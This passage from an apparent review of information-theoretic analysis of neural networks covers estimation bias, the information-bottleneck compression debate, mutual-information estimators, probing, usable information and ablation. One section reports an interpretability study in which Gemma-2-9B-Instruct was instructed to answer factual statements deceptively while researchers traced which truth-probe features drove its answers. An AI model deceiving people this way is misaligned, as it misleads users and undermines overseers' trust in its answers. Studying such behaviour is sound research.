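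The remaining bias scales as K(N + 1)/(2T), where K is the number of stimuli, N the number of neurons and T the number of recorded responses. It grows linearly with the number of neurons, although each added neuron doubles the number of patterns. In *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*, Macke, Murray and Latham found a similar rule for models that include correlations between pairs of neurons. If such a model describes the data well, its entropy bias is the number of parameters divided by twice the number of observations. Li, Tian and colleagues removed the bias by extrapolating from fractions of the data, and the corrections were small.

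They applied the method to four existing recordings, with 32 stimuli or positions in each, so the maximum information was 5 bits.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Neurons needed to halve uncertainty | Neurons needed to come within 1% of maximum | Decay rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, striped patterns | 8,991 | 63 | 613 | 0.010 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 | 0.012 |
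| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 1,485 | 174 | Not reached | 0.004 |
| Salamander retina, moving bar | 53 | Not reached | Not reached | 0.002 |

In all four, the remaining uncertainty about the stimulus fell exponentially with the number of neurons:

H(S|x) ∝ e^(−λN)

At a rate of 0.010, every 69 additional neurons halve it. For artificial neurons whose firing probabilities ρ vary independently from one stimulus to another, the researchers derived the rate:

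λ = −ln ( ⟨√ρ⟩² + ⟨√(1 − ρ)⟩² )

The angle brackets denote averages. If ρ is always the same, λ is zero, because the neurons carry no information. If ρ is 0.1 for half of the stimuli and 0.9 for the other half, with the halves chosen at random for each neuron, λ is 0.22. Adding about three neurons then halves the uncertainty.

The exponential law describes the fitted model, and earlier theory had predicted it for conditionally independent neurons. The rates come from recordings, but the recordings do not test whether the law would hold with the real correlations included. The model reproduced the correlations well for the striped patterns and less well for natural images and positions, but it missed strong correlations in the retina.

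Applying the method to an artificial network would require the same assumption about its units, and that assumption is often doubtful. Suppose two units are exact copies, each on for 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of wolves, and the classes are equally common. Together they carry 0.28 bits about the class, the same as either one alone. Treating them as conditionally independent given the class counts the same evidence twice and gives an estimate of 0.46 bits.

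## Estimating information in a whole high-dimensional layer

The estimates so far relied on a fixed set of regions or on the assumption that units are independent given the stimulus. One could instead treat a layer's whole activation vector as a single variable and estimate how much information it shares with the input or the class. This would require no borders between regions, but in an ordinary network the true value is almost no guide to what the network has learned.

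### Infinite information

Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden unit computes tanh(w × input) with nonzero w. Different inputs then give different activations. Each extra decimal place of the activation gives roughly one more decimal place of the input, or about 3.3 bits, and the number of places is unlimited. The mutual information between the input and the unit is therefore infinite, whether w is 0.1 or 100.

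Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the same is true of whole layers in deterministic networks (those that always give the same activations for the same input) if inputs and activations vary continuously. Such a network can keep detail in arbitrarily small differences between activations, so even a narrow late layer need not lose any.

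With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between the input and the layer is finite but still uninformative. In a tanh network, almost any choice of weights gives every input a different activation vector, so the vector identifies the input. If the inputs are equally likely, the mutual information is then the logarithm of their number, which is 12 bits for 4,096 inputs. The plug-in estimate of the layer's mutual information with the class equals the class entropy, as it does when each region contains one input. Training changes neither value, so an untrained network with random weights would give the same two.

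Treating single activation vectors as vehicles would avoid the need for regions, but it has the same drawback as drawing a separate region around each of Azhar's ten inputs. In both cases, the layer would never misrepresent any of the inputs.

To get a finite value that depends on the weights, we have to discard fine detail. We can add noise to the activations, sort them into bins, or count inputs in a chosen set of regions, as Azhar does. Each choice affects the estimate. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.15 and 0.35 for two dogs and 0.45 and 0.95 for two wolves, and we use bins that start at zero. Bins of width 0.4 separate the dogs from the wolves and give an estimate of 1 bit of information about the class, while bins of width 0.5 group one wolf with both dogs and give about 0.31 bits.

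| Bin width | Activations that share a bin | Information about the input (bits) | Information about the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | None | 2 | 1 |

Any unit that gives each of the four inputs a different activation reaches the values in the bottom row if the bins are fine enough. Coarser bins give some information about how the unit arranges the inputs, but that information depends on the bin width.

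### The information plane

The choice of bins became central to a dispute about how deep networks learn. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed analysing networks with the information bottleneck, an earlier theory of how to summarize one variable in order to predict another. In this literature X is the input, Y is the class and T is the layer's activation vector. A good summary minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

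The first term is the information the layer keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the class. A larger β gives more weight to prediction.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, which a rule divided into two classes of about equal size. The networks had fully connected tanh layers whose widths fell from 12 units to 2. To calculate the two quantities, the researchers divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. They repeated this for 50 random initializations, each with a different random training sample. They plotted the results on the "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, where each layer traces a path as the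 network learns.

In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they slowly lost information about the input, a phase Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks. However, when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, compression also reduced the layers' information about the class, which complicates this explanation.

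Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's calculation covered every possible pattern, so it had no plug-in bias from a limited sample. But the true value of I(X;T) in these networks could not fall. They recognized part of this problem, noting that mutual information cannot distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones, and recommended adding a little noise.

### Compression and the activation function

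In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced the tanh units with rectified linear units, whose activations have no upper limit, and used 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every rectified layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and rectified units in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

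They explained the difference with a model of a single hidden unit. The input follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh, and the result goes into one of 30 bins. Calculating the binned information for four weights gives:

| Weight | Binned information about the input (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 2.04 |
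| 100 | 1.15 |

With a small weight, the activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins. With a weight of 1, they spread over all 30 bins. With a very large weight, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the binned estimate approaches 1 bit. The estimate can therefore rise and then fall as a tanh network's weights grow from small values, although the true information is infinite at every stage. In a rectified unit, half of the inputs give an activation of zero, while the others spread over more bins as the weight grows.

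Saxe and colleagues also questioned whether the randomness of small batches causes compression and whether compression improves generalization. Training on the full data set at every step, which removes that randomness, produced a similar amount of compression. Some networks generalized well without compressing, and some that compressed did not generalize well. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about that part, but this happened while they were learning the task, not in a later phase. Their total information about the input could still rise.

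Others defended the compression claim by changing the estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argued for estimators that adapt to the activations. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* cites work that used adaptive estimators and found compression with any activation function, as long as training penalized large weights. But if the true mutual information is infinite or constant, a better estimator cannot show that it fell, only that some other property of the activations changed.

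### What the binned values measure

Goldfeld and colleagues identified that property as clustering. They first recalculated the binned information with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened towards the constant 12 bits. They then built networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit during both training and use, so that I(X;T) is finite and can change. A little noise did not harm performance. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on its validation images with no noise or with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

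In a noisy network, I(X;T) depends on how easily one can tell the activations of different inputs apart. For example, a single tanh unit might have four possible inputs, three from one class and one from the other. With slight noise, the four activations first move apart, and then the three from the same class merge. Four distinguishable inputs would give 2 bits, and only 0.81 bits remain after the merger. With stronger noise, the three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the classes separate. The amount of noise therefore determines whether the unit compresses.

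They then added noise to the original 12-digit network and compared two ways of training it.

| Training | Clusters | Compression | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tight | Yes | 97% |
| With a constraint that limited saturation | No tight clusters | Almost none | 98% |

The network that did not compress was slightly more accurate, which is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' claim that generalization does not require compression. But Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network and in a small network of leaky rectified units, which do not saturate, so saturation is not the only cause of clustering.

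The number of samples needed was a problem even in these small networks. Their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of at most about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the results.

Binning also stops working when a layer is wide. One experiment on a convolutional network for digits used only two bins per unit, one for negative activations and one for positive. The binned entropy was still about 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of images (10,000), in every layer and throughout training, so almost every image had its own combination of bins. Yet the distances between activations showed that images of the same digit had moved closer together in the last two layers.

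Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, describe the binned entropy as a measure of geometric size. It is zero if all activations share one bin, about the logarithm of the number of classes if each class has its own bin, and the logarithm of the size of the data set if each input has its own bin. Fixed bins measure absolute size, while bins that scale with the activations measure how clustered the activations are relative to their range. Doubling every activation therefore changes the entropy computed with fixed bins but not with scaled bins.

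They trained digit classifiers with a layer of two units so they could plot the activations directly. With a penalty on large weights, the activations shrank during training from an area of about 47 by 69 to 7 by 7, and fixed bins showed compression. Without the penalty, in a typical run the activations grew from about 45 by 36 to 88 by 116, and fixed bins showed expansion. The two kinds of network had almost the same accuracy, 96.6 and 96.4 per cent.

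Binned estimates of information about the class can still be useful for tracking training. Basirat and colleagues found that, in a network that overfitted, the estimate rose to 3.26 bits and then fell to 3.14, while test accuracy rose to 93 per cent and then fell to 90.

### Where the dispute stands

One way to avoid arbitrary bins is to study networks whose activations take a limited number of values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen did this in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) with low-precision activations, which let them calculate the information exactly. In the hidden layers, they found compression only in the last layer of tanh networks and none in rectified networks. The output layer showed both phases. Networks with many units per layer lost no information about the input even at low precision, so they showed no compression. They also confirmed that results can support or contradict the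 original claims depending on how the activations are binned.

The general claim that deep networks learn by fitting and then compressing did not hold up in these tests. Compression of the binned or noisy measure does occur, but it depends on the activation function, the regularization and the level of detail the measure keeps. Basirat and colleagues reported a consensus that this compression is geometric. Researchers still disagree about how often it occurs and whether it helps generalization. *Learning in PINNs*, a study of networks trained to solve physical equations, describes the claim as debated and notes that a universal method for exact measurement is still an open question.

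This result is relevant to the choice between clusters and informational regions. When fixed bins put each class in its own cell, the binned information about the class is high because the classes form separate clusters. Shea's clusters and the binned measure can therefore reflect the same separation between classes in a layer. But the measure doesn't determine the bins, just as it doesn't determine Azhar's borders.

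### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Once noise or a class label makes the true information finite, a researcher still has to estimate it from a sample. Nearest-neighbour methods do so from the distances between data points, without bins of fixed size. A version that Ross published in 2014 suits class labels. For each input, one finds the distance to the k-th nearest activation of the same class, and then counts the inputs of any class within that distance. If there are N inputs, of which Nc belong to the class and m lie within the distance, the input's value is approximately

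log₂ [ N k / (Nc m) ]

and the estimate is the average over all inputs. Suppose there are 500 dogs and 500 wolves, and k is 3. If the two classes are thoroughly mixed, reaching the third nearest dog usually takes in about three wolves as well, so m is 6 and the value is 0 bits. If the classes are well separated, m is 3 and the value is 1 bit.

These methods take little computation and work well in a few dimensions. In many dimensions, the nearest neighbours are no longer close. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if the finest details of a distribution are a tenth as wide as its range, one needs many more than 10^K samples in K dimensions. They report that traditional methods often break down when the two variables together have more than about ten dimensions. Hidden layers usually have far more.

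### Variational bounds

Variational estimators train a second neural network, the critic, to give each pair of values a score. Here a pair might be an activation vector t and a class y. The critic learns to give higher scores to pairs that occurred together than to pairs made by shuffling. For any critic S, the following inequality holds:

I(T;Y) ≥ average of S over real pairs − log₂ (average of 2^S over shuffled pairs)

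The best possible critic is the pointwise mutual information of the pair, plus any constant. In the first table of dogs and wolves, if the critic scores each cell by its pointwise mutual information, the first term is 0.125 bits and the second is zero, so the bound equals the true value. If the scores are half as large, the bound is 0.095 bits. A critic that scores every pair the same gives a bound of zero.

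The MINE estimator maximizes this bound directly. However, a few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the average in the second term. The estimate then varies widely between samples, and with limited data it may exceed the true value. Another estimator, SMILE, limits the scores in that term, which reduces the variation but introduces bias.

InfoNCE uses a multiple-choice task instead. The critic sees one activation vector and the K labels in a batch, and must give the highest score to the label that belongs to the vector. The estimate is the average of

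log₂ (K × share of the total exponentiated score that the correct partner receives)

A share cannot exceed 1, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits, however strong the true dependence is. This ceiling does not matter for ten equally common classes. About 13 of the 128 labels will match the correct one, and the critic has to score them equally. At best, the whole score is split among these labels, so the correct partner's share is about 1/12.8, and log₂ (128/12.8) gives the correct maximum of 3.32 bits.

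### Generative estimators

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves. MINDE, a recent example, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It compares how a model removes noise from one variable with and without the other variable as input. If the variables are independent, the two results are the same and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, MINDE estimates the mutual information by summing the squared differences between the results over all noise levels, with suitable weights.

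This avoids InfoNCE's ceiling, but the model has to learn everything about the variable, including what the two variables do not share. The calculation also has to start from slightly noisy data, so it misses information held in very fine detail.

### The limit on certified lower bounds

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that no lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can exceed order log N, where N is the number of samples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this form.

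Suppose 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different activation patterns. This would be likely whether the layer had a billion equally probable patterns (about 30 bits of entropy) or a trillion (about 40 bits), so the sample is not enough to establish the higher figure. Establishing each additional bit multiplies the number of samples needed by a constant factor. A method can report a larger value than the samples establish only by making assumptions about the distribution.

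The limit matters most for a layer's information about its input, which can be very large. It matters less for class labels, because information about the class cannot exceed the class entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand. For 10,000 inputs, log₂ N is 13.3 bits. The limit therefore does not prevent a useful lower bound on class information, such as one from a probe (a classifier trained on the layer's activations). A critic or probe may still fail to find the information, however.

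### Reliable estimates from few samples

Abdelaleem and colleagues showed that neural estimators can work with little data when the observed variables depend on only a few hidden ones. They generated ten pairs of hidden variables that shared 4 bits of information in total, and used fixed random networks to turn each side of the pairs into 500 observed variables. From 256 samples, their procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits and gave a margin of error.

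The procedure adds several checks to an existing estimator:

1. Train the critic while tracking its estimate on held-out data. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and report the training estimate from that point.
2. Repeat this with random fractions of the data, and extrapolate to an unlimited sample.
3. Increase the number of dimensions the critic uses internally until the estimate stops rising.
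4. If the estimates from the fractions do not lie close to a straight line, report that estimation has failed.

Estimating mutual information between two high-dimensional variables requires the dependence between them to have a low-dimensional structure. When 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, estimates from about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information. With 500 hidden variables, where each pair shared only 0.008 bits, that many samples did not give a reliable estimate. When the true value was 8 bits, the InfoNCE estimator stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits and the SMILE estimator greatly overestimated, but a version of SMILE that penalizes overly precise internal representations remained accurate.

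They also tested the method on pairs of images that shared only a class. For pairs of handwritten digits, the true mutual information was about 3.32 bits, and 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the estimate would have been too low. For photographs in ten classes, estimates from a critic trained from scratch were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When the critic used features from a pretrained image classifier, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits.

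Class information in a hidden layer is always low-dimensional in one sense. Everything an activation vector indicates about ten classes is contained in their ten posteriors, and nine of these determine the tenth. But the critic has to learn the function from the vector to the posteriors, which can be very complicated. The photographs show that learning it can require a lot of data even with only ten classes. The checks help detect failure, but Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that an estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight, if the critic is too limited or its training is unstable.

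### The 2026 comparison

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators from the three families and found that none was best in every case. They tested the nearest-neighbour methods KSG and WKL; the variational methods InfoNCE and two versions of MINE (DV and NWJ); and two versions of MINDE, a generative method.

Some of their tests used pairs of images with a known amount of shared information. In three of the tests below, both images in a pair belonged to the same one of ten classes, which gives 2.3 nats (3.32 bits) of shared information. In the other, the images had related levels of brightness, which gives 5 nats. The table shows the error in nats. "Slow" means the method exceeded the time limit, and "unstable" means it failed numerically.

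| Estimator | Digits, class | Digits, brightness | Photographs, 16 features | Photographs, 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Slow | Slow | 0.00 | Slow |
| WKL | Slow | Slow | 2.30 | Slow |
| MINE-DV | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| MINE-NWJ | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Slow | Slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | Unstable |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | Unstable | 6.50 | Unstable |

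KSG was the most accurate method with 16 features, although it is one of the simplest and needs relatively little compute. The variational methods also did well on features but worse on raw digits. MINDE-C was the best method for the 5 nats of shared brightness, which is consistent with the theory that generative methods work better when there is a large amount of information.

Accuracy also depended on the distributions of the individual variables. In a synthetic test with 64 dimensions on each side and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats when the variables were Gaussian. Transforming each variable to a uniform distribution leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it lowered the estimate to about 50 nats. Generative methods also tended to overestimate mutual information when samples were small.

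Reducing the data to a few features first greatly improved even the neural estimators. The variational methods failed completely on unprocessed photographs but were almost exact on the 16 or 512 features, which came from a network that the researchers had trained on the photographs beforehand. For a hidden layer, such a reduction can discard information about the class but cannot add any, so an accurate estimate for the features is only a lower bound for the layer. How close that bound is depends on which features the reduction keeps.

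## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

An accurate estimate of the information in a layer does not show that the network uses it. A region may carry information about a class even if a limited decoder, such as a linear classifier, cannot extract it, or if the network's later layers do not rely on it. A linear classifier could tell dogs from wolves using the hidden unit described earlier, but the network made no use of that information because the unit's outgoing weights were zero. Later layers can also rely on information that a linear classifier cannot extract.

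### What a probe measures

Researchers usually test what can be decoded from a network's activations by training a probe to predict some property from them while the network's weights stay fixed. One such property is a word's part of speech, since "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but a verb in "they love music". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, considered what a probe measures in BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence.

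They proposed that a probe estimates mutual information. If Y is the property and Z is the activation vector, a probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(Y|Z), so

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − average loss

A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound on the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. The usual advice was to keep probes simple, because a complex probe might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the activations. Hewitt and Liang had introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. These tasks give every word a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing the labels. Pimentel and colleagues replied that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, and that in terms of information there is no difference between learning the task and extracting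 the structure.

Their main theorem assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. One could then recover the sentence S from its vectors, at least in principle. The data processing inequality therefore applies in both directions:

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;S)

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same argument applies to any layer that keeps different sentences distinct, so raw mutual information cannot rank such layers.

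It can still compare a word's vector in context with a vector that depends on the word alone, since the latter does not identify the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues called the difference in information the gain. With perfect probes, the gain is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's part of speech, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. They estimated it in eleven languages, using word vectors from a system called fastText for comparison. Four of the results, in bits, were:

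| Language | Uncertainty about part of speech | Left after BERT vector | Left after word vector | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

Only five of the eleven estimates were positive. The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates mean the probes did not extract all the information in BERT's vectors, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, which depend more on context, all eleven estimates were positive, but the largest was 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

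*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that randomizing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent as a control to randomizing the vectors. Neither control defines how easy information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues ended their paper by asking for such a definition.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one a few months earlier. They start from a family V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f takes an activation vector z, or no input at all (written ∅), and gives a probability to every class y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach:

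H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y)

Usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing the activations:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that decoders may approach without reaching. The family V must allow a decoder to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

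A layer with two units, each either off (0) or on (1), shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely, and the layer uses an XOR code in which exactly one unit is on for a dog and both or neither are on for a wolf. The last three columns describe the next layer, which computes u = ReLU(h1 + h2) and v = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

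| h1 | h2 | Class | u | v | u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Wolf | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pair (h1, h2) determines the class, so the first layer has 1 bit of mutual information with the class. A linear decoder calculates a score w1h1 + w2h2 + b and converts it to a probability of "dog". For any weights, the scores of the two dog rows add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, as do the scores of the two wolf rows, so the decoder cannot give dogs a higher average score than wolves. Its lowest possible loss is 1 bit, which it reaches by giving every input a probability of 0.5. The layer therefore has no information about the class that a linear decoder can use.

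A straight line can still put three of the four combinations on the correct side, for an accuracy of 75 per cent, but the penalty for the error on the fourth outweighs the gain on the other three. A linear probe can therefore be more accurate than chance even when the usable information is zero.

In the second layer, u − 2v is 1 for dogs and 0 for wolves. A linear decoder with large enough weights can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Xu and colleagues say that computation creates usable information in such cases, "in violation of the data processing inequality". Their example is an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. But *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the inequality still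 holds, because processing has only made existing information easier to use.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because estimating it only requires finding the best decoder in a known family. Xu and colleagues proved that for suitably simple families, such as linear ones with bounded weights, the upper bound on the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

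Like mutual information, usable information has a pointwise version for single inputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise value can be negative when a decoder would have done better by ignoring the input. If 40 per cent of inputs are dogs but a decoder gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.10 for one of them, the value is log₂(0.10/0.40), or −2 bits.

### The decoder as a model of the later layers

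Choosing a decoder family means assuming something about what receives the layer's activations. Linear decoders are a natural choice, because each unit in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum. But the later layers together are not linear, and in the XOR example one further layer was enough to make the class available. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network could extract. It can also find information that the network does not extract, because training a probe chooses new weights for this one property, while the weights of the later layers are already fixed.

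The two extreme choices of family are both unhelpful. If V contains every function, each layer that keeps the inputs distinct has the maximum score, the class entropy. Suppose instead that V contains only the network's own later layers and the option of ignoring the input. As long as the network does better than guessing from the class frequencies,

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − the network's average loss

This depends only on the network's outputs, as does the confusion table for Azhar's decision regions, so both are the same at every layer. Only families between these extremes can rank layers, and the ranking depends on the family.

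*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses such intermediate families to compare networks, and includes a conditional measure of the usable information one representation adds to another. This can show that a certain kind of decoder would gain from one network's activations, but not that the network contains such a decoder.

One way to check whether a model uses the information a probe decodes is to compare the probe's prediction with the model's own answer to the same question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) did this with pairs of prompts that asked a language model whether one thing causes another and whether the reverse is true. A linear probe predicted the causal direction from a hidden state, and the model's final layer produced a yes or no answer in the same run. The researchers kept both prompts of a pair out of the probe's training data when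 testing on either, and used shuffled labels as a control. They concluded that language models can encode causal direction even when their yes/no answers fail to express it.

### Removing single units

The most direct test of whether a network relies on a unit is to remove it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in image classifiers by fixing one unit's activation at zero and measuring the change in the network's loss. They compared this effect with the unit's class selectivity:

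selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average activation for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Two hypothetical units in a network with ten equally common classes illustrate the difference between selectivity and mutual information. Each unit's activation is 1 for its preferred classes and 0 for the rest.

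| Unit | Preferred classes | Selectivity | Mutual information with the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Second | 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The second unit is less selective but more informative, because it divides the classes evenly. Morcos and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained networks. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of units but raised their mutual information with the class.

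Highly selective units were not especially important. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues reported qualitatively similar results when they used mutual information instead of selectivity, which suggests that mutual information was not a reliable guide to importance either.

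The information a unit carries about the class can differ from its importance to the network's output. In the XOR example, h1 alone has no mutual information with the class, since half of the inputs that turn it on are dogs and half are wolves. But fixing h1 at zero lowers the network's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent. Conversely, if two units are exact copies and either is enough for the correct output, each may carry full information about the class even though removing one has no effect.

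Later work qualified the result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately and found that many units mattered for a few classes, even though removing them hardly changed overall accuracy. Units were also more specialized in this way than random directions in activation space. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that copies of a unit can hide its importance, and that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks can perform well without selective units and that learning such units sometimes makes performance worse.

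### Removing a decodable property

A property such as part of speech usually depends on many units, so later experiments removed a direction in activation space instead of a unit. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses, and measure how the model's performance changes. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

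h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for h′ equals its constant term, as it would for every other input.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with amnesic probing showed no necessary connection between how well a probe performs and how much the model needs the property. It also cites a requirement from Canby and colleagues (2025) that the removal of a property be complete and selective. In the XOR example, a linear method would remove nothing, because the distinction has no linear trace, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not need it. A removal that is not selective deletes too much. If most of the wolves in a data set stand in snow, deleting a direction for snow may also damage the recognition of wolves.

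By 2026, researchers routinely warned that a network may not use the information that can be decoded from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property it is meant to find, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Researchers have recently tried to measure how often, and where, the information that can be decoded differs from the information the network uses.

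*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each, along with a summary vector from which they produce the answer. The researchers used linear probes to test whether the count could be decoded from each vector. They tested each vector's causal role with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

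| Vectors for patches with objects | Count decodable by a linear probe | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | Weakly | Present |
| Final layers | Accurately | Little |

The researchers suggest that by the final layers the summary vector already contains the answer and receives no more information from the patches. If so, a probe on the final patch vectors would detect a count that no longer affects the output. In the middle layers, the network depends on patch vectors from which a linear probe can decode little about the count. A researcher who used decoding alone to find where the network represents number would therefore favour the wrong layer.

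Tiwari and colleagues studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". The direction of an existing linear probe for truth was already known to affect the model's behaviour. The researchers split the activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation vector as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only about 12 per cent of the top features were the same in both rankings.

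They removed different sets of features of equal size and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Main test | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0–26.9% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The range in the main test is for sets of 16 and 54 features. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose the features in the top row for their estimated effect on the same answers, and the advantage was smaller on held-out statements. Another comparison avoids this problem because the researchers selected 16 features by combining alignment with the probe and how active each feature was, without using the model's answers. Removing these changed 17.6 per cent of answers, against 6.1 per cent for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe. Selecting by alignment alone can include inactive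 features, and removing those has no effect on the answers.

When the researchers removed shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model did not become more accurate. Despite the label "truth", the features seem to affect the model's tendency to answer "True" more than its use of the facts. These results come from one model and one probe, so they show that a good probe can be a poor guide to the features that matter, but not how common this is.

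Timing may be another source of mismatch. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that internal representations become readable before they become causal.

### Labelling units by mutual information

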